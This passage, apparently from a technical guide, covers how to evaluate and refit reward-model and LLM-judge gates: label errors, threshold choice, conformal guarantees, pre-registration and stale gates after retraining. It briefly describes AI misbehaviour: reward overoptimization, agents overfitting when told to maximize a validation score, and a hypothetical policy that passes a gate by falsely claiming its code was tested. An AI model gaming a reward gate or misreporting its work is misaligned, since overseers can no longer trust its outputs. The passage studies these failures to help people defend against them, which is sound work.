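More labels don't help if too many are wrong. Suppose a gate has a recall of 0.95 and passes two of 200 bad outputs, an FPR of 0.01. If the golden set also contains ten good outputs that the labellers wrongly marked as bad, the gate would pass 9.5 of these on average. That makes 11.5 of the 210 outputs labelled bad, so the measured FPR would be about 0.055, more than five times the true value. At a base rate of 10%, the estimated precision would fall from 0.91 to 0.66.

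When good outputs are rare in a random sample, labelling errors distort measured recall more than measured FPR. Suppose a sample of 2,000 outputs contains 200 good ones, and labellers get only 2% of each class wrong. They would label 232 outputs as good, of which 196 are good and 36 are bad. A perfect gate would pass only 196 of those 232, so its measured recall would be 0.845. Requiring a recall of 0.90 on this golden set would therefore reject a perfect gate, and a gate could meet the requirement only by sharing some of the labellers' mistakes.

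Li and colleagues' JEV study found that label errors can reverse a comparison between two judges. On 240 answers from HaluEval, a factuality benchmark, JEV disagreed with the supplied labels 30 times and GPT-6 disagreed 32 times. A team member then re-examined the disputed answers without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. With the corrected labels, JEV had ten errors and GPT-6 had four. The corrected error counts may be too low for both judges, because the team mostly rechecked answers where at least one judge disagreed with the label, which left in wrong labels that both judges agreed with. A team that rechecks its own golden set should therefore include a random sample of the cases where the gate and the label agree.

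Some golden sets don't use human labels. Huang and colleagues used labels from a larger language model, so the precision of 0.94 measures agreement with that model. The precision may be lower when measured against what helps the agent.

### Choosing between gates

Choosing the better of two gates can take fewer labels than proving that one meets a requirement. Collot and colleagues varied the size of the golden set in their simulation from 25 to 51,000 labels and checked how well each metric picked the best of three judges. Results improved quickly at first but mostly leveled off beyond 1,000 to 2,000 labels.

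This is a useful rough guide, but the simulation drew the judges' error rates uniformly. Judges drawn that way usually differ a lot, which makes the best one easy to find. Two versions of the same gate may differ by only one point. On 1,000 outputs, half of them good, the lenient gate's balanced accuracy has a margin of error of about ±2.2 points.

The uncertainty in an AUC estimate also depends on the number of outputs in each class, and the number of pairs can make a test look larger than it is. In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested detectors for a particular kind of false claim by AI agents, using 156 false claims and 118 correct ones. These form 18,408 pairs of one false and one correct claim, but the 95% interval for the best detector's AUC runs from 0.940 to 0.979. Two weaker detectors had AUCs of 0.898 and 0.888, with intervals that almost coincide.

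Testing both gates on the same outputs measures the difference between them more precisely, because the difficulty of the outputs then affects both. On 1,500 pairs of answers, JEV and GPT-6 were each right 92.5% of the time, and the interval for the difference was ±1.4 points. With separate sets of 1,500 pairs, it would have been about ±1.9 points, and each set would have needed about 80% more pairs to bring it down to ±1.4.

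### Choosing a threshold with few labels

A team can also build the uncertainty into the rule that chooses the threshold. Li and colleagues accept JEV's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise use GPT-6's. They want the lowest threshold at which this combination is at most two points less accurate than GPT-6 alone.

One study repeatedly drew small labelled sets from 1,850 pairs, chose a threshold on each, and tested it on the remaining pairs. When the threshold only had to keep the measured loss in accuracy within two points, the loss on the remaining pairs exceeded two points in 40% to 50% of draws, and more labels didn't fix this. Most pairs came from an easy benchmark, so the rule picked a lenient threshold that let through errors on a harder benchmark. When the pessimistic 95% bound on the loss had to stay within two points, the failure rate fell to about 5% with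 96 labels. Using a separate threshold for each benchmark cut it to 0.6%.

They then tried the cautious rule on two new sets of questions, with 100 labels for each. On the 570 remaining pairs, the combination was exactly as accurate as GPT-6, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost. With few labels, the cautious rule accepts a threshold only if it leads to almost no errors on the labelled set.

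### Thresholds with a guarantee

Several methods give a formal guarantee. *Neyman-Pearson classification* applies the earlier idea of a maximum FPR to a limited golden set. It sorts the $n$ bad outputs by score and places the threshold at the score of one of them, so that $j$ bad outputs score higher and pass. If the limit is α, the probability that the true FPR exceeds it is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{j}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

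assuming no tied scores. The method uses the largest $j$ that keeps this probability below a chosen level, such as 5%.

*Conformal risk control* instead limits the average error over many possible golden sets. For FPR, it uses the loosest threshold for which $(j+1)/(n+1)$ is at most α. The table compares the two methods for a maximum FPR of 5%.

| Bad outputs in the golden set | Neyman-Pearson lets through | Conformal risk control lets through |
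|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 200 | 4 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 49 |

With fewer than 59 bad outputs, Neyman-Pearson classification can't provide this guarantee. Conformal risk control gives a looser threshold, and so higher recall, but a weaker guarantee. With 200 bad outputs, the average FPR is just below 5%, but the true FPR would be above 5% for about 45% of golden sets. A team that chooses one threshold and uses it for months probably wants the stronger guarantee.

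*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) applies these ideas to LLM judges. Several judges compare chatbot replies and abstain when they are unsure. The method first finds a threshold for each judge separately, then scales all the thresholds by one common factor, so the final search is over a single number.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) limits the share of wrong verdicts among those a judge is confident enough to give. This share differs slightly from precision because it also counts correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge first relies on its own knowledge. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, it abstains. The method sets the two uncertainty thresholds with the exact binomial bound.

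For one pair of thresholds fixed in advance, 59 verdicts without an error are enough to show an error rate below 5%. But the method searches many pairs, and the best-looking pair may have done well by luck. A conservative version of the method divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of pairs. With 10,000 pairs, it would need 238 verdicts without an error.

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, choose which outputs to pass from a whole batch. The steps are:

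1. Use part of the labelled data to train a scorer, and keep the other $n$ labelled outputs for calibration.
2. For each new output, count the bad calibration outputs that score at least as high. Add one and divide by $n+1$ to get a *p-value*, which is small when few bad outputs score that well.
3. Sort the $m$ new outputs by p-value. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most α$k/m$, and pass the first $k$ outputs.

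The expected share of bad outputs among those that pass is then at most α. A single batch can still be worse.

Gui and colleagues tested this on trivia questions and chest X-ray reports and found that a few hundred labelled examples were enough. For trivia, they also tried trusting the model's own probability that its answer was correct, but this let through more errors than intended.

Their finding about sample size probably doesn't extend to rare good outputs. With $n$ calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so at an error limit of $\alpha$ the method must pass either at least $m/(\alpha(n+1))$ of the $m$ outputs in a batch or none. When they had 500 labelled examples, they used 150 for calibration and tested batches of 500 new answers. At an error limit of 5%, the method therefore had to pass at least 67 answers or none. The stronger of their two models got three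 quarters of the questions right, which made that minimum easy to reach, and the method passed about half of its good answers. The weaker model got about half right, and almost nothing passed. At a base rate of 10%, a batch of 500 has only 50 good outputs, so the method would nearly always pass nothing.

### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees require the golden set and the later outputs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change the probabilities. Random samples from the same stream are exchangeable. A golden set from one policy usually isn't exchangeable with outputs from another, and training the policy on the gate's verdicts can also break the assumption. According to *Dear Algo*, a guarantee for future outputs also requires the procedure for selecting the threshold to be frozen.

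In Shen's study, a bound stopped applying as soon as the judge was used on outputs from a new source. The judge accepted no wrong attempts from the merge tools. Shen then used it on 132 attempts by two language models, five of which failed an automatic check for code that doesn't parse or declares something twice. The judge accepted four of those five. The published rates imply that it accepted between 67 and 85 attempts, so those four make up at least 4.7% of its acceptances, already above the 2.5% limit from the first test. (The judge's task was to compare the meaning of each attempt with the developer's solution, so arguably it wasn't checking for invalid code.) A larger golden set of tool-written attempts would have tightened the original limit but might never have revealed this problem, because finding it takes labels on the new models' own outputs.

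## Why fix the threshold and the pass marks before seeing the results?

People who test a gate choose a metric, a threshold and a pass mark, and can change any of them after seeing the results. The lenient and strict thresholds from the running example show how much this can matter. At a base rate of 10%, each of the following pass marks would look reasonable on its own.

| Pass mark | Lenient | Strict |
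|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 85% | fails (72.5%) | passes (92.3%) |
| Balanced accuracy of at least 0.75 | passes (0.825) | fails (0.735) |
| Recall of at least 0.90 | passes (0.95) | fails (0.50) |
| Precision of at least 0.50 | fails (0.26) | passes (0.65) |

A team that chooses its metric after seeing the results can find a reason to approve or reject either gate. Someone who has worked on a gate for months and then measures a precision of 0.26 may sincerely conclude that recall was what mattered. *Pre-registration* prevents this by requiring the team to write down the metrics, the threshold rule and the pass marks before it sees any test results.

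More labels wouldn't help, because the rates in the table are already exact. They also wouldn't help if someone moved a pass mark from 0.90 to 0.88 after measuring 0.89. The error from choosing the threshold on the test data, however, shrinks as the test set grows.

### Why the best threshold looks better than it is

A team usually has to choose its threshold from data. Yeste and Rosso raised the average F1 on one task from 0.41 to 0.57 just by tuning thresholds. The problem arises when a team uses the same labels to choose the threshold and to report how well it works. Every measured result is partly luck, and the best one probably owes more to luck than most.

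We can calculate the effect exactly for one common rule, which is to use the strictest threshold that still passes 90% of the good outputs in the golden set. If there are $n$ good outputs and $k$ of them pass, the threshold is the $k$-th highest of their scores. The score of a new good output is equally likely to fall in any of the $n+1$ gaps above, between and below these $n$ scores, and $k$ of the gaps are above the threshold. The average true recall is therefore $k/(n+1)$.

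| Good outputs in the golden set | Measured recall | Average true recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.857 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.891 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.899 |

Medical researchers often choose a test's cut-off and report its accuracy using the same patients. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues warned in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (2008) that this can make a test look too accurate.

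Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the effect on real data. They pooled 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, with 44,503 participants, 10% of whom had major depression. They treated the pool as the whole population, so they knew the true accuracy of every cut-off. The cut-off with the highest Youden's J was a score of 8 or more. Its sensitivity (recall on people with depression) was 80.4%, and its specificity (1 − FPR) was 82.0%.

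They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and chose the cut-off with the highest J in each sample. The table shows how many percentage points the samples overstated accuracy by, on average.

| Participants | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 4.9 | −0.3 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | −0.6 |

With the cut-off fixed at 8 in advance, the average error was below one point at every sample size. Most of the bias is in sensitivity because a sample of 100 contains only about ten people with depression. A random golden set has the same weakness if 10% of the outputs are good. The true shortfall is also larger than the table shows, because the table compares each sample's result with the true accuracy of the best cut-off, and the cut-off chosen in a sample is usually worse.

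The chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 and from 5 to 11 in samples of 1,000. Levis and colleagues point out that researchers who find an unusual cut-off often conclude that their patients need a different one. Here every sample came from the same population, so chance alone produced the variation. Chance could also explain why a team finds a different best threshold for each type of prompt.

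### With enough labels, the bias is small

Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, studied gates that decide whether an assistant should offer a hint at a pause in a conversation. About 12% of pauses need a hint (the positives). For each of 21 systems, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on 26,410 validation pauses and tested it on 28,058 others. Choosing the threshold on the test pauses instead would have raised F1 by only 0.0016 on average and 0.0041 at most, and wouldn't have changed any ranking. Training nominally the same gate twice made a bigger difference, 0.0070. The validation and test sets each had more than 3,000 positives, while the largest samples in the depression study had about 100.

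Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, found something similar for training settings such as the learning rate. They trained 36,000 models on five data sets and compared choosing the settings on validation data with choosing them on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by an average of 1.8 points on the smallest data set (2,767 examples) and 0.1 points on the largest (60,000 examples). For 35 of the 40 combinations of model type and data set, the increase was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

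When they tuned every model on the test set, the ranking hardly changed: only two pairs of neighbors swapped places. But when they tuned one model at a time on the test set and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 models moved up in the ranking. Comparing two gates is like the first case, because both get the same unfair advantage. Checking a gate against a pass mark is more like the second, because tuning on the test set raises the gate's score but not the mark. So choosing the threshold on the test set does less harm when a team only wants to know which of two gates is better.

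Teams with few labels can reduce the bias by repeatedly dividing their labelled examples into one part for choosing and another for scoring, then combining the results, as *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes. The combined figure measures how well the choosing procedure works on average, but any one threshold that procedure produces may do better or worse.

### Using one golden set many times

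Even a large golden set can mislead a team that tests many ideas on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 *holdout* examples (labelled data kept out of training), each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. No classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on such data.

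They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a simple vote. The vote was over 63% accurate on the holdout set. Each attribute happened to match the holdout labels slightly better than chance, and the vote combined these small coincidental advantages into a larger one. The same could happen to a team that drafts hundreds of rubric criteria for an LLM judge and keeps those that agree with the golden set.

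Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout set. If a result on the training data is close to the result on the holdout data, the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added. The analyst can then use the holdout set to check a very large number of ideas, as long as few of them are overfitted.

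Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, studied repeated decisions to accept or reject changes to a classifier. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes, and at most one was adopted based on scores on a fixed test set. The simplest rule adopted the best-scoring change if it beat the current version at all. Over 30 runs with 2,000 test examples, this rule adopted about 390 changes, 75 of which brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 examples. With 10,000 test examples, there were still 71 such changes out of about 430 adopted.

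More data probably helped so little because many of the changes made almost no difference, and any lucky gain was enough for a change to be adopted. Requiring each change to pass an ordinary significance test at the 5% level cut the number of false improvements to four with the smaller test set and three with the larger. A method named REUSE reduced it to zero. REUSE shows the proposing model only whether each change was adopted, and it divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all the comparisons that could arise from any sequence of decisions. The final classifiers were about equally good under REUSE and the simplest rule, so the false improvements did little lasting harm in this experiment.

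Hiding the scores helps because a short series of yes-or-no answers gives the developer little information about the test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives an example with 5,000 validation examples and up to 50 submitted models. The developer learns only whether each model beats the best so far, and the process stops after seven improvements. With 95% confidence, the first model's measured accuracy is then within 2.4 percentage points of its true accuracy, and the seventh improvement's is within 4.7 points.

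They also tested this with AI agents that developed models for eight tasks, one of which was training a reward model. The agents did about as well with yes-or-no answers as with full scores. But when the researchers told agents to do whatever it took to maximize the validation score and gave them the validation data, the agents overfitted badly. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. The risk from reusing a golden set therefore depends partly on how hard someone tries to raise the score.

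Reusing a test set is more dangerous when the team can change the metric after seeing results. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) considers benchmarks with several criteria, where developers can ask for the best score so far under any weighting of them. Over a range of conditions, the extra test data needed to make up for adapting to earlier results grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The paper's experiments used deliberate attacks, and it leaves open how often ordinary development causes the problem. Still, a team has this kind of freedom if it reports recall, precision, AUC and balanced accuracy and decides later which matters most.

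### What a careful pre-registration looks like

Zhang's earlier experiment with weak unit tests is a good example. Before collecting even pilot data, Zhang set a margin of 1.5 percentage points. The weak tests would count as harmless only if the 95% upper bound on the loss from training on them was below that margin, which it was.

Every claim in the paper has one of three labels. *Confirmatory* claims answer questions that Zhang registered before the relevant data existed, and *exploratory* claims come from analyses that Zhang devised afterwards. The third label marks checks of the measuring instruments, and Zhang committed to publishing the results of these checks whatever they were. Zhang also registered the criteria for repeating the study on two other models before generating any data from them.

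The registration records two failed audits. Before the main experiment could start, a hand audit of 24 programs had to confirm that the procedure for labelling false positives worked. Zhang threw out the result because eight of the verdicts depended on quirks of the test suites. A replacement audit failed because evidence overturned six of its 20 verdicts that a program was wrong. Zhang admits that this second failure was predictable from the numbers in the registration.

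Zhang then required every future check to come with a calculation showing that it has at least an 80% chance of passing if the instrument works. Teams that test gates could adopt the same rule. It would exclude the earlier recall test on 100 good outputs, which a gate with a true recall of 0.95 would pass only 44% of the time.

Zhang also wrote three versions of one conclusion in advance, planning to choose among them based on what share of the false positives were truly wrong programs. This prevents a researcher from describing a weak result in strong words.

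In an exploratory analysis, Zhang found that the model trained on weak tests did worse on one group of new tasks, but Zhang had defined that group after seeing the data. Zhang then tried to measure how much freedom the analysis had by listing 106 valid ways to do it. The chosen one ranked only 43rd by statistical strength. After adjustment for the alternatives, the p-value was 0.09 or 0.39, depending on the method, and the adjustment covers only one of the choices that Zhang could have made differently.

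US medical device regulation applies a similar idea to software updates. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker of an AI-based device tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what results they must achieve. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release updates that follow the plan and meet its criteria, without a new application for each one. Reward-model gates rarely have a regulator, but someone outside the team can keep the registration and the test labels.

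### A sample registration

Suppose the team from the running example wants a gate that screens outputs for a human expert. The expert can read at most five outputs for each good one, so precision must be at least 0.20. The team also wants to keep at least 90% of the good outputs. It could register the following.

| Item | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Population | One output from the current policy for each of 6,000 randomly drawn prompts. The expected base rate is 10%. |
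| Labels | Labellers follow a written definition of "acceptable" and don't see the gate's scores. A second labeller rechecks every output marked acceptable. |
| Split | A random 3,000 outputs are for choosing the threshold. The other 3,000 stay sealed for the test. |
| Screen | If the AUC on the first half is below 0.75, the team stops and leaves the test half sealed. |
| Threshold rule | Use the strictest threshold that passes at least 95% of the acceptable outputs in the first half. |
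| Pass marks | On the sealed half, the one-sided 95% lower bound must be at least 0.90 for recall and at least 0.20 for precision. |
| Failure | The team reports the result and doesn't use the gate. It may try once more, with 3,000 newly labelled outputs. |
| Other analyses | The team reports them as exploratory, and they can't change the decision. |

The AUC floor follows from the pass marks. At a base rate of 10%, a scorer with a recall of 0.90 needs an FPR of at most 0.40 to reach a precision of 0.20. An ROC curve that gets steadily flatter and passes through the point with that recall and an FPR of 0.40 has an area of at least 0.75. A scorer with a lower AUC almost certainly can't meet both marks, so testing it would waste the sealed labels.

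The recall requirement determines the sample size. The sealed half should contain about 300 good outputs, enough for a gate with a true recall of exactly 0.95 to succeed 95% of the time. But the threshold rule is only designed to give a recall of 0.95, and the true recall may differ, which lowers the chance of success to about 85%. With 2,000 outputs in each half, the chance would be about 67%, which is too low under Zhang's 80% rule. The precision requirement matters less here because the lenient threshold's precision of 0.26 is well above 0.20.

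A gate has to meet both pass marks, so one that truly falls short on either has at most a 5% chance of passing. If meeting any one of several marks were enough, the chances of wrongly meeting each mark would add up. A second attempt raises the 5% risk to almost 10%, so the registration limits the number of attempts.

The second labeller is needed because bad outputs wrongly marked acceptable can make even a perfect gate fail a recall test. Rechecking only the outputs marked acceptable should remove most of these errors and would take about 700 extra readings.

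### When the plan no longer fits

It is better to pre-register the rule that produces the threshold, as the sample registration does, than the threshold itself, because a number fixed in advance may be wrong for later data. When Talukder and Haque applied the same selection rule to different gates, it gave thresholds from 0.13 to 0.70, so no single number would have suited them all.

The pass marks in the sample are based on the expert's capacity and how many good outputs the team is willing to lose. If either changes, the team can change the marks, as long as it does so before unsealing the test labels.

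If a team learns during the test that its plan is unworkable, for example because the labelling instructions were ambiguous, it should say what it changed and why, and report the result under both the original plan and the new one. Readers can also consider which way the change pushes the result, since a change that lets a failing gate pass needs a much better justification than one that weakens the team's own claim. Zhang several times revised the rules for deciding which programs were truly wrong, but each revision could only weaken the paper's claim, and the share of truly wrong programs fell from 69% to 48%.

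Pre-registration doesn't fix a bad metric. A team that registers an accuracy of at least 85% can follow its plan and still accept a gate that rejects everything. A registered margin can also be too large. Zhang's 1.5-point margin was most of the main model's improvement on new tasks, so the weak tests could have removed much of that improvement and still counted as harmless.

The time to question the metrics and pass marks is therefore before registration. One quick check is to calculate the scores of a gate that passes everything and a gate that rejects everything. Under the sample registration, the gate that passes everything fails with a precision of 0.10, and the gate that rejects everything fails with a recall of 0.

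## What can go wrong when the gate is refitted between training phases?

A registered test measures how one gate performs on one policy's outputs. If training continues, the policy changes, and many teams *refit* the gate by retraining it on newer data or replacing it. Refitting can help when the old gate no longer works well on the policy's outputs, but nobody has tested the new gate's threshold, error rates or weaknesses.

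### Gates go stale

A gate can have very different error rates on different policies. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B's FPR, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, was 0.32 on math solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but 0.83 on those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Most of the models recognized right answers well, and slightly better when a stronger model had written them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that strong models' errors are harder to detect because strong models carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument, while weak models often contradict themselves.

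Precision can rise even when a gate declines in this way. Suppose a gate has a recall of 0.95 on both policies and the two FPRs above, and the base rate is 30% for the weak policy and 60% for the strong one. Precision rises from 0.56 to 0.63, but passing everything from the strong policy would already give 0.60, so the gate now improves precision by only 0.03. Youden's J reflects the decline, falling from 0.63 to 0.12.

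Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not stages of one training run. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a reward model for individual reasoning steps that lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on, but there is still little direct evidence from training runs.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured what refitting gains. They sorted nine models into a weaker, mostly older group and a stronger, mostly newer one. They then trained three judges in three different ways on answers from one group or the other. Each judge had to pick the right answer from a pair by the same model. On hard math problems, judges trained on the weaker group's answers were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the stronger group's. Training on the stronger group's answers instead raised accuracy there in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The stronger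 answers weren't simply harder to judge, because eight of the nine refitted judges did better on them than on the weaker ones. (These were pairwise tests, so they don't show what happens to a threshold.)

A policy that trains on the gate's verdicts can make the problem worse. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model learns from the initial policy's outputs, which mostly deserve low scores, so it becomes unreliable at the high scores that later outputs receive. Since at least 2020, some developers have responded by labelling the updated policy's outputs and retraining the reward model on them. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the underlying problem, *overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgments. As they trained a policy against a smaller reward model, the smaller model's scores kept rising, but the gold model's scores rose and then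 fell.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated refitting with the same method. In each of four rounds, they collected new gold labels on the current policy's outputs, trained a new reward model and trained the policy against it. With the first reward model, policies that moved far from their starting point had negative gold scores. By the fourth round, policies that moved just as far still had positive scores. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The models were tiny (the policy had 410 million parameters), so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger ones.

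### The old threshold changes meaning

A refitted gate can give scores from 0 to 1, as the old one did, and still use a different scale. Suppose each new score is the square of the old one. The outputs stay in the same order, so AUC doesn't change, but only outputs that the old gate scored above about 0.71 now clear a threshold of 0.5. A team that checks only AUC won't notice that the gate has become stricter.

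Talukder and Haque, who studied gates that decide when to offer hints in a conversation, found that thresholds transfer badly between models. They calculated the threshold at which each of six models would raise a false alarm at 2% of the pauses that needed no hint. These thresholds ranged from 0.205 to 0.725, a factor of 3.5. In the worst case, a small Gemma model lost 28.0 F1 points when it used another model's threshold.

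A refit usually changes less than a switch to a different model, but their results include a comparison closer to a refit, between two versions of RoBERTa-large trained with different recipes and the same context length. The thresholds for a 2% false alarm rate were 0.640 and 0.820. Using the first threshold with the second version would have raised the false alarm rate to between 5% and 10%. Changing the context length but not the recipe moved the threshold by only 0.005. A light refit may therefore barely move the threshold, but the team has to measure this.

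There is a quick repair that needs no labels. The team scores one batch of outputs with both gates and sets the new threshold so that both pass the same share. If refitting only stretched the scale, this recovers the old threshold exactly. (Both gates must score the *same* batch. Matching the pass rate across phases would make the gate stricter whenever the policy improved.)

The repair fails if the new gate ranks the outputs differently. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score machine learning proposals. Selecting the top 30% under each version is equivalent to matching the pass rate, yet the selections differed considerably:

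| Change of judge | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% |

Some of the disagreement over individual proposals is probably random variation, because the judges sampled their answers. Still, converting old scores to new ones with a single curve removed less than 8% of it.

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so no threshold could separate them. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It also worked normally on code review. A team therefore has to test a new judge on the kind of output it will score, and reading a few of the judge's explanations isn't enough.

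### When labels come only from passed outputs

Teams often refit a gate on labels they collected after it had acted. In the screening example, the expert reads the 3,650 outputs that pass at the lenient threshold and records which are good. These labels form a large training set and require no extra labeling, but they include none of the outputs the gate rejected.

Every output in this set passed the gate, so recall and FPR measured on it are both 100%. The 50 good outputs among the 6,350 rejects are missing from it, and a random audit of 500 rejects would find only about four of them.

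Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the *selective labels* problem in 2017. Their main example was bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also discusses. Courts find out whether a released defendant fails to appear or commits another crime, but not what a detained defendant would have done. Earlier judges' decisions therefore determine which cases a new risk model can learn from.

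The usual correction for a skewed sample is to give more weight to under-represented kinds of cases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail here, even if the earlier decisions used no hidden information. A gate with a threshold is an extreme case, because outputs below the threshold are never labelled and the sample contains none to give more weight to. For its exact estimates, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also assumes that every kind of case has some chance of being labelled.

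*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes another approach, in which a model predicts the missing labels. For a gate, this mostly shifts the problem to the predicting model, because it too would have learned only from outputs that passed.

Refitting can leave the gate's true FPR very uncertain. Suppose a refitted gate passes 900 of the 950 good outputs in the expert's records and half of the 2,700 bad ones. Its true recall is between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on how it treats the 50 good outputs that the old gate rejected. But its true FPR could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85, because nobody has tested it on the 6,300 bad outputs that the old gate rejected. A high FPR is quite possible. If the old gate rejected every answer that lacked a proof, then every answer in the expert's records has one, and the new gate has had no chance to learn that a proof is required.

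Unlike a court, a team running a gate can still label a rejected output later. The team should store the rejects and label a random sample of them. It can find more good outputs by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. Suppose 40 of the 50 good outputs the gate rejected are among the 1,000 highest-scoring rejects. Labelling 300 of those 1,000 and 200 of the rest would find about 12 good outputs, three times as many as a uniform random sample of 500.

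The team then has to re-weight the results by the sampling rates. The sample finds more good outputs, but the estimate of how many the gate lost improves by less. Its standard error falls only from about 24 to 19, because a good output far below the threshold is unlikely to be sampled but gets a large weight if it is.

### Results from different phases stop being comparable

Suppose the gate passed 36.5% of outputs in phase one and passes 62.5% in phase two, after a refit. The policy may have improved until half its outputs are good, with the gate's TPR and FPR still at 0.95 and 0.30. Or the base rate may still be 10%, with the same TPR but an FPR that has risen to about 0.59. In the first case 76% of the outputs that pass are good, and in the second only 15% are. The pass rate is the same in both cases, but labelling a random sample of 50 from all the policy's outputs would almost certainly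 show which one holds, since about 25 would be good in the first case and about five in the second.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had LLM judges grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national high school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five changes from one model version to another shifted the average score, by up to 133 points. A school that changed versions between two years could therefore have seen its average score fall by 133 points even if its students' writing hadn't changed. Calibrating both versions against human-scored essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points, although the versions still disagreed about individual essays.

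Correlation with human scores revealed little about such differences. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for every judge in the study, although the judges' average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points. Like AUC, correlation does not change when all of a judge's scores shift by the same amount.

The direction of the shift is also hard to guess. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen had become more lenient, contrary to the common belief that newer judges are stricter. Larger or newer judges aren't reliably more accurate, either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and found a robust gain from one size to the next only between the two smallest. It found no robust gain between successive releases of another model, MiniMax.

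If the policy and the gate both change, the team can separate the two effects by holding one fixed. Scoring stored phase-one outputs with both gates shows how the gate changed. Labelling a random sample of phase-two outputs shows how the policy changed. The team can also use the earlier correction for a judge's pass rate, but each phase needs its own TPR and FPR.

### Old errors can come back

Suppose the old gate makes 100 errors on 1,000 labelled outputs and the refitted gate makes 80. Refitting may have fixed 20 errors and added none, or fixed 70 and added 50. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term *negative flip* for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In the second scenario the negative flip rate is 5%, even though the gate makes fewer errors overall. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that these errors can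 disrupt later processes, which may have come to rely on the old model being right.

Some negative flips are probably unavoidable. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) cites earlier work in which two models that differed only in their random starting weights still had many negative flips. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) blends the weights of the old and new models, which cut negative flips in text classification by up to a factor of three without losing the improvement in accuracy. Blending is easy to try if both gates have the same architecture, but it could restore the weakness that the refit was supposed to remove.

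Errors that return after a refit are more dangerous if the policy trains on the gate's verdicts. Suppose the phase-one policy learned to pass by claiming that its code had been tested. The team adds examples of this to the gate's training data, and the policy stops doing it in phase two. If the team then trains the phase-three gate only on phase-two outputs, the training data contains no examples of the trick, and the gate may start accepting it again.

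Keeping old training data should help, though in Wolf and colleagues' experiments most of the benefit probably came from having more data, not from keeping examples of old mistakes. They got the best results by training each reward model on the data from all rounds so far, which also gave the later models more data. When they kept the amount constant by sampling from all rounds, the result was only slightly better than using the latest round alone.

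In Singh and colleagues' experiments, training on the stronger group's answers changed accuracy on the weaker group's answers by between −3.3 and +2.1 points. They also continued training existing judges on new answers instead of starting again. On the new answers, two of the three continued judges came within a point of judges trained from scratch, and the third was 3.3 points behind. On the old answers, the continued judges did better than the ones trained from scratch in two cases and worse in one. These averages are reassuring, but they would hardly change if a gate stopped detecting one rare trick, which is all a policy needs to exploit the gate.

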